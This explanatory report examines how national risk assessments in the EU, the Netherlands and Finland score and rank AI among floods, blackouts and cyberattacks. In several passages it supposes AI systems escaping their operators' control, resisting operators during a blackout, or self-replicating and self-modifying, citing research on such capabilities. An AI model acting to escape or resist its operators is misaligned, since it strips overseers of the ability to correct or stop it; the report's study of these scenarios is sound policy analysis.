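# How national risk assessments outside the UK and US rank artificial intelligence

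## What is a national risk assessment, and how does it rank a risk?

A national risk assessment is a government's periodic comparison of the dangers facing its country, usually by likelihood and impact. It rates floods, pandemics, power cuts, industrial accidents and cyberattacks on common scales to help officials decide how to divide money and attention among them. The assessment produces a risk register, a list of risks that the government publishes or keeps secret and may update between assessments.

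Artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent candidate for these lists. Specialists expect harms ranging from fraud and easier hacking to accidents in hospitals or power grids. The most extreme is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Civil protection agencies have long experience with some of these harms and none with others. AI's place in a national risk assessment, if it has one, depends partly on the danger it poses and partly on the procedure used to rank risks.

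### What the assessments are for

Governments use the results of these assessments to decide how to manage risks and to inform wider policy, according to *National Risk Assessments*, a 2018 comparison of twenty countries by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. An overview from IRGC (2018), which studies risk governance, lists more specific uses: contingency planning, guiding local and regional authorities, and working out which emergency capabilities a country needs.

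These practical uses affect which risks get onto the list. An emergency planner wants to know how many generators, hospital beds or boats to have ready, and can work that out for a flood. The exercise is less useful for a danger that no rescue service or stockpile would obviously help with.

A civil protection agency or a ministry of the interior or defence usually writes the assessment, with contributions from other ministries, scientists and the companies that run infrastructure. *National disaster risk assessments in Europe* (Pursiainen and Rød, 2021) examined eight published assessments. The Finnish one came from the Ministry of the Interior, the Danish one from the Emergency Management Agency and the Dutch one from a network of analysts linked to the national public health institute. How far the assessment binds ministries also varies. In Israel the cabinet approves it and every ministry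 must work from it, according to the OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*. Norway's assessment describes the risks and leaves each ministry to decide how to handle those in its own field.

### From a list of hazards to a place on a grid

To begin a national risk assessment, officials and experts list whatever could seriously hurt the country, including dangers whose source the government cannot control, and then shorten the list. Within the European Union, each government decides which risks are its "key risks". The European Commission's *Reporting Guidelines on Disaster Risk Management* (2019) allow it to leave out even a high-impact risk if the event is very unlikely. A government could therefore leave out a catastrophic AI scenario, meaning one in which AI causes harm at or beyond the top of the country's impact scale, if it judged the scenario very unlikely.

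For each risk that remains after screening, assessors write a scenario, a specific course of events that represents the whole risk. "Flood" alone is too vague for experts to score, so the scenario might describe a January flood that overtops the dykes in three towns, drives 40,000 people from their homes and closes the main railway for six weeks.

The experts then estimate the scenario's likelihood, either as a probability within a stated period or as an expected frequency. They also estimate its impact, the harm it would do to people, the environment, the economy and society. The quality of the evidence behind the two numbers can vary widely. Pursiainen and Rød found that Norwegian analysts used historical data to estimate the probability of natural hazards, but for malicious attacks relied on expert judgement and methods closer to social science. For deliberate harm, Switzerland scores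 plausibility instead of likelihood, based on the attacker's intent and ability and on whether the attack is feasible. Ireland's defence department trains its expert groups to apply the scales consistently.

The last step is the matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other, most often with five levels each. The European Commission encourages governments to give every level a numerical range, because otherwise people who didn't take part in the assessment can't tell whether "level 4" means a hundred deaths or ten thousand.

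ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, has a further step called risk evaluation, in which the government compares each result with a threshold to decide whether it can tolerate the risk. Only one of the eight assessments that Pursiainen and Rød studied did this formally. In most countries, then, the process ends once the risks are plotted on a grid. Sweden's civil contingencies agency left out risk evaluation because it thought acceptable levels of risk were nearly impossible to determine.

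### Why the grid is not a ranking

The grid may do little to rank the risks. Suppose, for example, that a government has scored four scenarios from 1 to 5 on each axis.

| Invented scenario | Likelihood | Impact | Likelihood × impact | Likelihood + impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on hospitals | 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| Heatwave | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| River flood | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| National blackout | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

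The cyberattack ranks first under any sensible rule, because no other scenario scores higher on either axis. The order of the other three depends on the rule. Multiplying the scores puts the heatwave ahead, but the scores only label steps on a scale, and a 4 need not be twice a 2. If each step stands for a tenfold rise in frequency or damage, average annual damage depends on the sum of the two scores, and the three scenarios tie. A minister who worries most about the worst day would put the blackout first among the three, while a mayor planning for next winter would choose the flood.

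The single impact score also doesn't show how different kinds of harm were weighted. The blackout might rate 5 for the economy and 1 for the environment, and somebody has to decide how much each counts before giving it a single 4. The European Commission suggests that governments consider separate matrices for human, economic, environmental and political or social impact, because the units differ. A government that does this has four matrices, and a different risk could rank highest in each.

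If the same government adds AI and chooses a wave of fraud with cloned voices as the scenario, experts might give it a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 1. An AI-assisted attack that stops payments for two days might get 3 for both. A system that escapes its operators' control and disables power and communications for weeks might get a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5. All three are AI scenarios, so the government's choice among them largely determines where AI ranks before experts score it.

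Floods have this problem too, since a ten-year flood and a thousand-year flood sit in different corners of the matrix. But hydrologists have long records from which they can estimate how frequency falls as severity rises, so they can place several floods on one curve. Nobody has such a record for AI, though this need not exclude it from an assessment. The European Commission accepts the precautionary principle as a ground for including a risk in the analysis when the consequences would be substantial and irreversible and nobody can assess the likelihood accurately.

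### Threat assessments and foresight reports

Governments also write about danger in other documents, and AI often appears in some of them but not others. A threat assessment is a report by an intelligence or security service on hostile actors such as foreign spies, terrorists and criminal hackers. It usually does not score their threats against natural or accidental dangers. A foresight report is a government study of possible futures. It is meant to widen thinking and does not set priorities for emergency planning. *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks*, an OECD working paper, describes foresight as exploring how risks might interact in several imagined futures, without trying to predict a single one.

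A threat assessment can easily cover AI as a tool. A security service that follows foreign hackers will notice when they start to write malicious code with a chatbot. It has less reason to cover an accident, or an AI system that acts against the wishes of everyone involved, because neither involves an enemy. Foresight reports can cover those cases because they don't have to estimate a probability. A national risk assessment is the hardest of the three to write, because it needs a scenario that experts will agree to score.

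These documents overlap. According to the OECD, Israel's emergency management authority merges threat assessments from several agencies into the national risk assessment. But a government can publish a good deal about the dangers of AI and still leave AI out of its national risk assessment. Its emergency planners may then have no AI scenario to prepare for.

### Four ways for AI to appear

AI has its own entry when an assessment lists it as a separate risk. This may be the most serious treatment, but some assessments list risks without scoring them. An entry without a score shows that officials considered AI, but not whether they think it is a greater risk than, for example, drought.

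AI can also be part of another scored scenario. In the invented example, the attackers who shut down the hospitals might use AI to find the weak point in the network. The experts' scores would then take account of AI, but readers couldn't tell how much it contributed. The scenario would also cover only the harm from a cyberattack, leaving out AI accidents and loss of control.

An assessment can also treat AI more loosely as a driver, meaning a development that makes other risks more likely or more harmful but has no score of its own. For example, a chapter on trends such as climate change and an ageing population might also cover how AI lowers the cost of disinformation and speeds up hacking. Such remarks affect the ranking only if the experts revised their scores because of them, and the document may not show whether they did.

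Finally, the assessment may not mention AI at all. The assessors may have judged AI harmless, finished before it drew their attention, or put it in a classified annex. Their brief may also have been too narrow to include it. The 2018 Italian assessment in Pursiainen and Rød's sample, for example, dealt with earthquakes, volcanoes, tsunamis, floods, droughts and forest fires, so it would have left out AI however serious the assessors considered the risk.

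### The European duty to report

*Decision No 1313/2013/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) requires members of the European Union to assess disaster risks. It also set up the Union's civil protection mechanism, a system for mutual help in disasters. Governments had to send the European Commission a summary of their risk assessments by December 2015 and every three years after that. A 2019 amendment reset the deadline to 31 December 2020, so the next summaries are due at the end of 2026. It also widened the contents to cover a country's ability to manage its key risks. Governments may withhold information if disclosing it would harm their essential security interests. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would repeal the Decision. According to the legislative tracker BILL, the repeal would take effect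 in January 2028, and governments would then have to share their assessments at least every five years.

This duty does not require governments to consider AI. The European Commission's template is non-binding and covers emerging risks only "where appropriate". Its annex lists risks on which the EU already had laws or policies in 2019. These include floods, animal diseases, offshore drilling and cyber-security, but not AI. The list is not presented as complete, and it predates the EU's legislation on AI.

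The duty was also supposed to make national results comparable, so that the Commission could see which dangers European countries share. Pursiainen and Rød rated the eight assessments on how each defined risk, how it understood the process and what methods it used. They concluded that quality was too uneven, and the methods too diverse, for a scientifically sound comparison between countries. Three assessments gave their results as verbal descriptions, four used rough scales such as low, medium and high, and one was fully quantitative. Most handled uncertainty only in words. One official who prepared a national assessment told them that ISO 31000, the standard meant to bring the methods together, was made for organisations and did not suit a whole country.

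Their sample was small, eight of the 31 assessments submitted to the Commission, and they call their own ratings subjective. They also suspect that published assessments are better than average, which would make the full set even harder to compare. On the other hand, the study predates the 2020 and 2023 rounds, for which governments had the new template, so practice may have converged since. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a "4" in one country means the same as a "4" in another. Coarser features are more comparable across countries: whether AI appears, in which of the four forms, and with what scenario.

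### The OECD and emerging risks

The OECD cannot demand reports, and it mostly contributes a method for risks that the usual procedure handles badly. Its *Framework on management of emerging critical risks*, published in 2024, covers risks that cross borders, are highly uncertain and can spread through whole systems. A risk counts as emerging if it is new, or if it is familiar but changing under unfamiliar conditions. In the framework's seven steps, a government detects such risks early, assesses them and shares the information, checks its own capacity for gaps, sets priorities among possible remedies, holds exercises, writes adaptable plans, and carries them out through its ordinary budget and policy.

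South Korea's system illustrates the early steps. After the 2022 crowd crush in Seoul's Itaewon district, the government set up a centre that scans data for new hazards, and a committee evaluates them twice a year. National drills now include some of these hazards, such as electric vehicle fires. The OECD grades governments on each of the seven steps, from "nascent" to "pioneering". The grades measure how well a government looks for new risks and prepares for them, but they don't show where any particular risk should rank.

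The OECD has been more direct about AI itself. *Mapping emerging critical risks*, a 2024 working paper by Polchar and Alfonzo Santamaria, includes the misuse of AI among emerging threats. A separate OECD expert group reviewed about 250 sources, listed 36 potential risks from AI, and chose ten priorities after a survey of its members and further discussion. These include more sophisticated cyberattacks, disasters in critical systems, and unexpected harm from AI systems whose objectives do not match human preferences and values. In the survey, members rated how important each risk was and how much anyone could do about it, but not how likely it was. None of the ten is a scenario, so a government would have to write one before it could place the risk on its own matrix.

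## How do the Netherlands treat AI?

Dutch analysts have long written the kind of scenario that the OECD's list of AI risks lacks. For the 2022 national risk assessment, they wrote more than sixty and asked experts to score them. None is devoted to AI. AI appears as one of Russia's tools in a scored disinformation scenario and, without a score, as an example of a danger that may build up over ten to twenty years. Much the same organisations have since covered AI in a trend analysis, a threat assessment and a foresight report. The last two deal only with AI, but neither compares it with floods, pandemics or any other risk on the Dutch list.

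### More than sixty scenarios

The Dutch national risk assessment is the *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022). The National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security (NCTV) commissioned it from the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, a network of analysts with seven core members: the public health institute RIVM, the research bodies TNO, SEO and WODC, the Clingendael Institute for international relations, and the general and military intelligence services, AIVD and MIVD.

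The analysts sorted dangers into nine themes, from natural disasters to cyber threats, and wrote short storylines for each. In January and February 2022, experts met to score how likely each storyline was within five years and how badly it would hurt six national security interests: territory, physical safety, the economy, the environment, social and political stability, and the international legal order. These interests break down into eighteen criteria, such as deaths, costs and damage to the democratic rule of law.

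| Likelihood | Chance within five years | Impact | Deaths | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Under 0.05% | Limited | Under 10 | Under €50 million |
| Unlikely | 0.05–0.5% | Considerable | 10–100 | Up to €500 million |
| Somewhat likely | 0.5–5% | Serious | 100–1,000 | Up to €5 billion |
| Likely | 5–50% | Very serious | 1,000–10,000 | Up to €50 billion |
| Very likely | 50–100% | Catastrophic | Over 10,000 | Over €50 billion |

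The network rated only two scenarios as catastrophic, a flood from the sea and a pandemic slightly worse than COVID-19. It does not multiply the likelihood and impact scores or produce a single ranking, and it leaves priorities to the government's security strategy. It does highlight nine scenarios, in no particular order, that are relatively likely and have a relatively high impact.

One of the nine scenarios involves AI. In it, Russia stirs up Dutch arguments about refugees and COVID-19, partly with deepfakes (AI-made images, video or sound that pass for real). Meanwhile, tension with NATO rises over pushbacks of migrants and a Russian show of military force. The experts rated the impact serious and the scenario very likely, which means a chance of at least 50% within five years. They scored the whole campaign, and Russia could run most of it with human writers, so the scenario might well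 get the same ratings without the deepfakes.

The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid scored five cyber threat scenarios, none of which has AI in its name. An attack on a cloud provider is likely and very serious, which puts it among the nine as well. Ransomware in hospitals and an attack on the control systems of a chemical plant are both unlikely, with considerable impact. The other two are a configuration error at a large internet company and collateral damage from a cyberattack. The full storylines are in a separate report on cyber threats. An attacker in one of them may use AI, but the diagram has a single position for the attack as a whole.

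The analysts also mentioned AI briefly elsewhere. They expected it to help balance the electricity grid during the energy transition, and warned that grid operators would have to watch for new ways for hackers to get in. They expected that people without technical knowledge would soon be able to make convincing deepfakes.

### Latent threats and wild cards

In its chapter on cyber threats, the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid names advanced AI-driven cyberattacks as a latent threat (*sluimerende dreiging*), alongside quantum computers that could break today's encryption. A latent threat does little direct harm to national security now but could do considerable harm in ten to twenty years. It may develop gradually or through a series of small events that each look harmless but together become serious. It often has a tipping point after which it is very hard to reverse, and people may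 recognise that point only in hindsight. Other latent threats include antimicrobial resistance, a shortage of technical staff to keep infrastructure running, and climate change.

The network's other unscored category is wild cards, scenarios that people can conceive of but find hard to imagine happening. Their consequences are very uncertain, though analysts usually expect them to be severe. Loss of control would fit this definition well. Individual wild cards are covered in the reports on each theme rather than in the main report.

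The categories "latent threats" and "wild cards" exist because the regular scenarios look only five years ahead. The analysts point out that a danger may need action today even if it matters only in ten or twenty years, so calling AI-driven hacking latent did not mean dismissing it. But because they describe both categories only in words, neither appears on the risk diagram, the only place where a minister can compare these dangers with others, such as floods.

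Climate change is a useful comparison because the network treats it as both a latent threat and a driver of other risks, yet still includes it in the ranking. Experts scored three of the nine scenarios with climate change as a driver, rather than climate change itself: a heatwave with drought, a hurricane in the Caribbean part of the Kingdom, and wildfires. The analysts explain how a warmer climate affects each one. The Dutch method can therefore handle a driver well when analysts write scenarios for its consequences and explain how it affects them. Climate change also has its own section in the main report as a cross-cutting subject, as do hybrid threats, the energy transition and tensions in society, but AI does not.

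AI-driven hacking fits the definition of a latent threat less well than climate change does. Its point of no return is hard to identify, since defenders can also adopt new tools. The timescale also looks outdated. The experts finished scoring in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by the end of 2024 the Dutch security services were already describing AI-assisted attacks as something happening now.

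### The 2024 trend analysis

The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid next covered AI in *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024* (2024), which the NCTV requested to help update how the government carries out its security strategy. Alongside the main report, a longer, more detailed volume describes what has changed in the themes of the 2022 assessment and treats organised crime as a separate, tenth theme. A second part surveys technologies that may affect national security. It covers AI first, before space technology, quantum technology, robotics, photonics, energy technology and biotechnology.

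Within two years, AI had gone from an example in the cyber chapter to a heading of its own, though as a technology to follow rather than as a risk. Its influence also extends beyond hacking and disinformation. The analysts expect AI to make a difference in infectious diseases, among other themes, both now and in the future.

The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid thinks AI could both reduce and increase the threat from infectious diseases. AI could speed up the analysis of DNA from possible pathogens and help to check waste water for disease. It could also make it easier for malicious people to learn about dangerous agents and how to produce them, though they would still need money, materials and somewhere to work. The network concludes that the overall threat has not changed significantly since 2022.

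The judgement that the overall picture is stable may be fair for disease in general, but it is little help in deciding where a biological attack now belongs on the grid. The 2022 assessment includes a scenario for a terrorist attack with a biological weapon under a different theme, international and military threats. Experts rated it unlikely, with considerable impact. Better access to information could make such an attack more likely, even if AI also helps hospitals recognise an outbreak sooner. These effects need not cancel out, because the first mainly changes the likelihood and the second mainly changes the impact.

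The analysts were more definite about extreme weather, floods and wildfires. They wrote that both the likelihood and the impact of these are increasing, and backed this with projections from the national weather institute. No comparable projections exist for AI misuse, which may explain why, for disease, the analysts concluded only that there are effects in both directions.

### The security services' analysis of December 2024

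In December 2024 the two intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) and the counterterrorism coordinator (NCTV) published an analysis of AI alone, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Strengthened threats in a world full of artificial intelligence"). All three took part in the 2022 assessment, the services as members of the network and the coordinator as its client. The analysis uses the assessment's six security interests as chapter headings but leaves out the scoring. According to an annex, the services used the interests to describe how AI can threaten national security, without establishing how large the threat is.

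Their main finding is that AI probably strengthens nearly all existing threats to the Netherlands. In the conclusion they make a slightly weaker claim with more confidence, that AI very probably strengthens various existing threats, though how much varies by use. "Probably" and "very probably" express confidence in a judgement and are unrelated to the likelihood classes of 2022. The Dutch word *waarschijnlijk* ("probably") appears in both documents, but in the risk assessment it means a 5 to 50% chance that a particular event will happen within five years.

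The evidence is strongest for territorial security, which in the Dutch scheme includes digital networks. States are building AI into weapons and military planning, where it can cut decision time from days to minutes or even seconds. Hackers use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to gather information about targets, write convincing phishing emails in languages they don't speak, and produce malicious code. The services add that AI's influence on cyberattacks was not yet clearly visible, and they describe it more as an aid to familiar kinds of attack than as a source of new ones.

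Social and political stability is the other interest for which the AIVD, MIVD and NCTV could cite cases. In July 2024 the AIVD, the MIVD and the Dutch police helped disrupt a Russian influence campaign that used AI to create fake profiles on X. Extremists share manuals for generative AI and have circulated AI-made propaganda, including videos with an artificial newsreader. The services think AI has probably increased the volume and reach of such material, but they doubt that it radicalises more people, because what leads to violence varies so much between people.

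The services worry that the Dutch economy could become dependent on AI suppliers. A company or foreign state that supplies AI to the Netherlands could gain leverage over the government, and in the most extreme case a foreign government could sabotage vital processes through the AI built into them. For the international legal order, the services are concerned about the race for technological leadership between the United States and China. They found no malicious use of AI against the Dutch environment, but they mention the electricity and cooling water that data centres consume.

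They were least worried about physical safety. In late 2024 they did not yet consider AI a substantial threat to it, mainly because most applications were digital. They considered three ways this could change. Terrorists could get hold of military AI, which they thought unlikely in the coming years. Saboteurs could trick the software in self-driving cars. And AI could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. On the last point they cited a test by the American research organisation RAND, which found that the language models of the time could not give such help, and researchers who had used generative AI to design working proteins that do not occur in nature.

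That judgement depends more than the others on the AI systems of 2024. The services expected AI to spread into robots and vehicles, and expected that applications which then required rare expertise would become cheap and easy to use.

### If the technology is not the threat

AIVD, MIVD and NCTV base their whole analysis on the premise that the threat to national security comes from particular uses of AI and the intentions of its users, not from the technology itself. For example, people can ask ChatGPT to summarise a long report or to write a phishing email, and the same technology can steer a car or a weapon.

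If this is right, a risk register should list the things people do with AI, such as sabotage, espionage and disinformation, and treat AI as a driver behind them rather than give it its own entry. This makes practical sense, because an entry for AI-assisted hacking would overlap with the existing entries for hacking, and the government might count the same damage twice. The same cyber specialists would also have to respond whether a person or an AI wrote the malicious code.

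But the services did not ask whether any of the 2022 scores should change as a result, though some are obvious candidates. The experts thought deliberate attacks on Dutch infrastructure were relatively unlikely, partly because operators protect themselves and partly because an attacker needs both the ability and the motive. They gave ransomware at a telecoms company the lowest likelihood on the scale, under 0.05% in five years. According to the services, language models now let people carry out attacks that would otherwise be beyond their technical skills. This weakens one of the reasons for the low score, but it would take a new expert session to judge whether the score should change.

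The width of the classes adds to the problem. If the true chance of a hospital attack was 0.06% in 2022 and AI has made it eight times as likely, the chance is now 0.48%, which is still classed as "unlikely". AI could make dozens of scenarios several times more likely without changing the diagram much. This loss of detail is tolerable for any single risk, since nobody can estimate such chances precisely, but it could hide most of the effect of a technology that strengthens nearly all threats at once.

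The premise that AI is not a threat in itself also fits poorly with accidents, which involve no hostile user. The network deliberately covers accidents as well as attacks, and the 2022 assessment includes many. Experts scored an accident at the Borssele nuclear power station, a failing ammonia tank and a configuration error at an internet company without considering anyone's intentions. Nuclear technology could also be described as no threat in itself, but the assessment's diagram includes the Borssele accident.

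The services also depart from their premise in places, by describing dangers that don't require bad intentions. They warn that careless use of AI can unintentionally harm national security, with consequences ranging from discriminatory decisions to the failure of vital processes. They call it a large and possibly dangerous shortcoming that nobody fully understands how modern language models arrive at their answers. They also ask what would happen if a system stopped working properly in a society that depends on AI.

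The services' favourite comparison for AI is electricity, a general technology that spreads into everything. No government lists electricity itself as a risk, but the Dutch assessment lists a national blackout, which it rates likely and serious, because so much of the country stops when the power fails. An equivalent scenario for AI would be the failure, on a specific day, of a system on which hospitals, banks or grid operators had come to depend. No one would have to intend harm for this to happen, and the scenario, like the blackout, would not duplicate an existing entry.

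The services described the fear that AI systems could take control from people as contested, and wrote that AI would certainly not mean the end of humanity. They judged that no system at the time could independently survive, copy itself and modify itself, but they did not rule this out for the future and noted research in which advanced models managed some of the tasks involved. They considered the chance of any effect on national security very small for the time being.

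A scenario with a very small chance of happening still belongs on the diagram, at the left. The Dutch scale has a class for events with a chance below 0.05% in five years, which includes the Borssele accident. The network wrote such scenarios to find out whether major accidents could affect the whole country or only a region. A stronger reason for leaving out loss of control is that experts might not agree on a storyline, or might have so little evidence that their scores would be guesses, but the services do not make that argument. They expect malicious people to account for most of AI's effect on national security in the coming years. This is plausible, but watching for such people is also the job of intelligence services.

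### Three futures from the Clingendael Institute

The AIVD and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure then commissioned a set of scenarios from the Clingendael Institute. The resulting report, *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues, 2025), looks three to five years ahead. TNO, which is also part of the analysts' network, has also studied AI safety scenarios.

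The researchers interviewed experts and held a workshop with people from think tanks, government and the AI sector. They built the scenarios around two uncertainties: whether the Netherlands and the rest of the European Union will have access to the most advanced AI, and how far AI will spread into daily life. They combined these into four possible futures, then added a third question about the availability of open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. They dropped the future closest to the present and kept the other three.

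In the first scenario, powerful open-source AI is available to everyone, including terrorists. A swarm of drones controlled by an AI navigation system evades jamming and hits five container ships in the port of Rotterdam, and the police don't know who sent it. Deepfakes flood the 2029 European elections.

In the second future, almost every part of the economy uses AI agents, systems that plan and act without step-by-step instructions. Dutch hospitals sort emergency patients automatically, faster and more accurately than before. But many junior lawyers, designers and programmers lose their jobs, and a new weapon from the United Arab Emirates upsets the military balance within weeks. The researchers add that a failure in automated triage could endanger patients.

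In the third scenario, only the United States and China have advanced AI, and Europe depends on the United States. Electricity demand surges after an upgrade to household robots, and the Dutch grid fails for days. Russia, which chose Chinese technology, finds that China can halt Russian power stations and warehouses through software updates.

Gomes and colleagues estimated how much each of the three futures would harm the six security interests. Dependence on the United States or China would do the most harm, with high ratings for all six. A world full of AI agents gets high ratings for the environment, social and political stability, and the international legal order, and medium ratings for the other three. Open-source AI for everyone would do the least harm, with a low rating for the international legal order and medium ratings for the other five.

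The Clingendael ratings can't be transferred to the 2022 diagram, although they resemble half of a risk assessment. The network ties its impact classes to figures where it can, such as 100 to 1,000 deaths. Clingendael rates impact as low, medium or high without such thresholds, so "high" could mean serious or catastrophic. Its futures are also much broader than the network's scenarios. Dependence on American or Chinese AI lasts for years and includes many separate events, while experts in 2022 scored specific events such as a flood in a particular region.

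The drone attack on Rotterdam is close to something analysts could score. It has a place, a method and a target, and they could estimate the casualties and how many weeks the port would stay closed. The power cut in the third future would be even easier to score because a national blackout is already on the diagram. Experts would only have to decide whether AI's demand for electricity makes a blackout more likely.

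The researchers deliberately gave the scenarios no likelihoods, because they regard forecasts in such a fast-moving field as "impossible as well as detrimental". They offer the scenarios as a way to think about what could happen. But the experts in 2022 also had to rate the likelihood of NATO breaking up, which they judged somewhat likely, and of the Islamic State seizing power in Morocco. It isn't obvious that the next five years of AI are harder to judge than those events. The likelihood classes are wide, with the middle three each covering a tenfold range, so an expert can choose one without a precise estimate.

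The researchers dropped the future closest to the present, which gave policymakers more to think about, as foresight is meant to do. An emergency planner would want that future included, because a continuation of current trends may be the most probable of the four.

The Clingendael researchers see the danger in much the same way as the services, but not identically. They write that the real risk lies in how governments, companies and citizens build AI into society, not in AI itself. This shifts attention from hostile users to everyone who relies on the technology, so the risks can include the faulty triage system and the overloaded grid. The researchers explicitly exclude artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as intelligent and adaptable as people across most tasks. Their scenarios extend the trends they saw in narrower systems, so none involves an AI that escapes human control.

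Some of their advice is specific enough for a civil protection agency to use. They want licences and built-in no-fly zones for advanced drones, independent checks on software updates for any machine that can move by itself, and a minister for digital affairs whose office would have a permanent role in looking ahead and would report every year on AI, including safety incidents. A record of incidents would especially help the people who score risks, because they could count how many had occurred.

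### No successor yet to the 2022 scores

The network published assessments in 2016, 2019 and 2022, so a three-year schedule would have produced another in 2025. None appears to be public, and Dutch government papers from 2026 still cite the 2022 analysis as their basis. It is unclear whether work on a new one has begun.

Russia invaded Ukraine just after the expert scoring sessions of early 2022. In an afterword, the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid acknowledged that the invasion made several scenarios more likely, but it did not change the scores. It explained that to change them properly, experts would have had to validate the scenarios again and score them in new sessions.

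For AI too, the positions on the diagram stay the same until the experts meet again, however much the services or outside researchers write about it. The next Dutch summary for the European Commission is due at the end of 2026, and the five-year period for which the experts estimated the likelihoods ends in early 2027.

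## How do Finland, its Nordic neighbours and Estonia treat AI?

In the national risk assessment that Finland's Ministry of the Interior published on 2 November 2026, officials link AI to wide-ranging threats such as an increase in cyberattacks. None of the fifteen threat scenarios in the previous edition, from February 2023, is named after AI. Finnish officials have discussed AI at greater length in a foresight report on cybersecurity in 2035. Estonia rates likelihood on a scale that could cover slow-moving dangers. Sweden has put its signals intelligence agency in charge of coordinating AI-related cybersecurity.

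### Fifteen threat scenarios

Finland completed its first national risk assessment in 2015 and its second in 2018. The third, the Ministry of the Interior's *National risk assessment 2023* (2023), came out less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It covers relatively sudden incidents that would force the authorities to depart from their normal work or even ask other countries for help. Each branch of government identified threats in its own field and considered how they would affect society's vital functions, which the country cannot do without.

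The Security Committee's *Threats*, a web page from the body that coordinates Finnish preparedness, lists the fifteen scenarios. They fall into four rough groups.

| Group | Threat scenarios in the 2023 assessment |
|---|---|
| Hostile or violent acts | Information influence; pressure by political, financial or military means; military attack; large-scale arrivals of migrants, including those that another state uses as a weapon; terrorism and similar violence against crowds or the structures of society; violent unrest |
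| Economy | Disruption of the public economy; disruption of the financial system |
| Essential services | Disruptions in energy, communications networks, transport, health security, water and food |
| Accidents | Large-scale or long-lasting accidents |

The news agency Xinhua counted 21 scenarios and disruptions in the same assessment (*Russia-Ukraine conflict destabilizes Finland's foreign policy position*, People's Daily Online, 2023). Its count is probably higher because some headings cover more than one event.

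The six scenarios in the first group mostly describe what people do, and the other nine describe what stops working, whatever the cause. This makes it easier to cover AI risks without adding a new entry. Deepfakes before an election would belong under information influence, and a foreign supplier's threat to cut off AI services would belong under political and financial pressure. If a faulty AI system shut down part of the electricity grid, officials could treat it as a disruption in energy supply without deciding whether anyone intended it. Such an accident is harder to place in the Dutch security services' approach, which starts from the intentions of AI's users.

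However, a heading such as "disruptions in energy supply" doesn't show which causes officials considered. A storm and an AI system that resists its operators could cause the same blackout and leave the same homes without heating, but engineers can start repairs as soon as a storm has passed. With the AI system, they might have to regain control of it first, and a plan based on storms would not cover how to do that.

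The focus on sudden incidents also makes it harder to include AI risks that build up gradually. If a hospital chain gradually hands its scheduling to one AI supplier, for example, there is no sudden incident until the supplier fails. The Dutch analysts put such dangers in a separate category, latent threats. A Finnish official would have to cover the same risk by writing a scenario about the day the supplier fails.

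The ministry describes the scenarios in words, using the same structure for each. An official can easily add a sentence about AI, because nobody has to score it. But a reader will find it hard to tell from that sentence whether AI makes the danger slightly worse or ten times worse.

The 2023 edition is not an exhaustive list of risks and does not set out how to respond to them, according to a preparedness circular from the Finnish Lutheran church (Suomen evankelis-luterilainen kirkko, 2023). The edition focuses particularly, according to the circular, on the vulnerability of digital services and the growth of hybrid influence, meaning hostile pressure short of open war, such as sabotage, disinformation and hacking. AI is relevant to both, so both were obvious places for the ministry to include it when work on the next edition began.

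### The assessment of November 2026

The ministry's project for the new edition runs from August 2025 to the end of October 2026. *Kansallista riskiarviota 2026 valmistelevan työryhmän asettaminen* (2025), the ministry's order appointing a working group, requires the project to update the general assessment and write a risk assessment for critical infrastructure.

Officials now see an accumulation of crises as the greatest danger to Finland, according to Demokraatti's *Riskiarvio* (2026), a newspaper account of the general assessment. A cyberattack or sabotage of the grid could cause widespread power cuts. If these lasted, they would stop payments and communications, then begin to interrupt deliveries and the water supply. Each crisis does more damage if the country has had less time to recover from the last one. Officials consider a major blackout entirely possible, but do not predict when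 it might happen or who would cause it.

The officials regard prolonged hybrid influence and political pressure as the hardest threat to counter, because it has no clear beginning and the usual responses, such as tighter border control or higher military readiness, don't work against it. A military attack would cause the worst destruction, but Finland has straightforward and well-practised means of defence. They also discuss pandemics, a large oil spill in the Baltic Sea, shortages of critical supplies and climate change.

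The assessment mentions AI at least in connection with cyberattacks. Suomenmaa's *Kansallinen riskiarvio tuo esiin datakeskuksiin liittyvän terroriuhan* (2026), a news report on the same edition, mentions wide-ranging threats from AI and gives more frequent cyberattacks as its example. On the day of publication, Veli-Pekka Kivimäki of the Finnish Security and Intelligence Service (Supo) said that AI allows more and faster activity in cyberspace and that the race between attackers and defenders is speeding up. Supo describes Russian cyberattacks on Finland as continuous.

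AI is therefore at least a driver in the new edition. It is less clear whether the ministry also gives it its own entry. Demokraatti's long account covers threats from trade wars to viruses but does not mention AI. This is only weak evidence that the ministry leaves AI out of the main dangers, because a journalist chose what to cover.

Kivimäki's point about speed matters more in the Finnish assessment than it would in one that scored each attack separately. Suppose a water company needs ten days to recover from an attack. If attackers strike once a month, the company recovers before the next attack. If AI lets them strike every five days, the second attack comes halfway through the repairs, even though neither attack is worse than before. An assessor worried about crises piling up would look for this effect, which scoring a single attack would miss.

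The new edition also raises the threat of terrorism against data centres. AI matters here for a different reason, because the computers that run it and other digital services are the target. The more hospitals, banks and ministries depend on a data centre, the more harm an attacker can do with an ordinary bomb.

Dependence can also cause several services to fail at once without any attack. If five services each have a 1% chance of failing in a given month, and the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail that month is one in ten billion. If all five rely on the same AI supplier, and it has a 0.1% chance of failing that month, the chance of losing all five is at least one in a thousand. Each service might look fairly safe to the ministry responsible for it, and only someone who looked at all five together would notice the danger.

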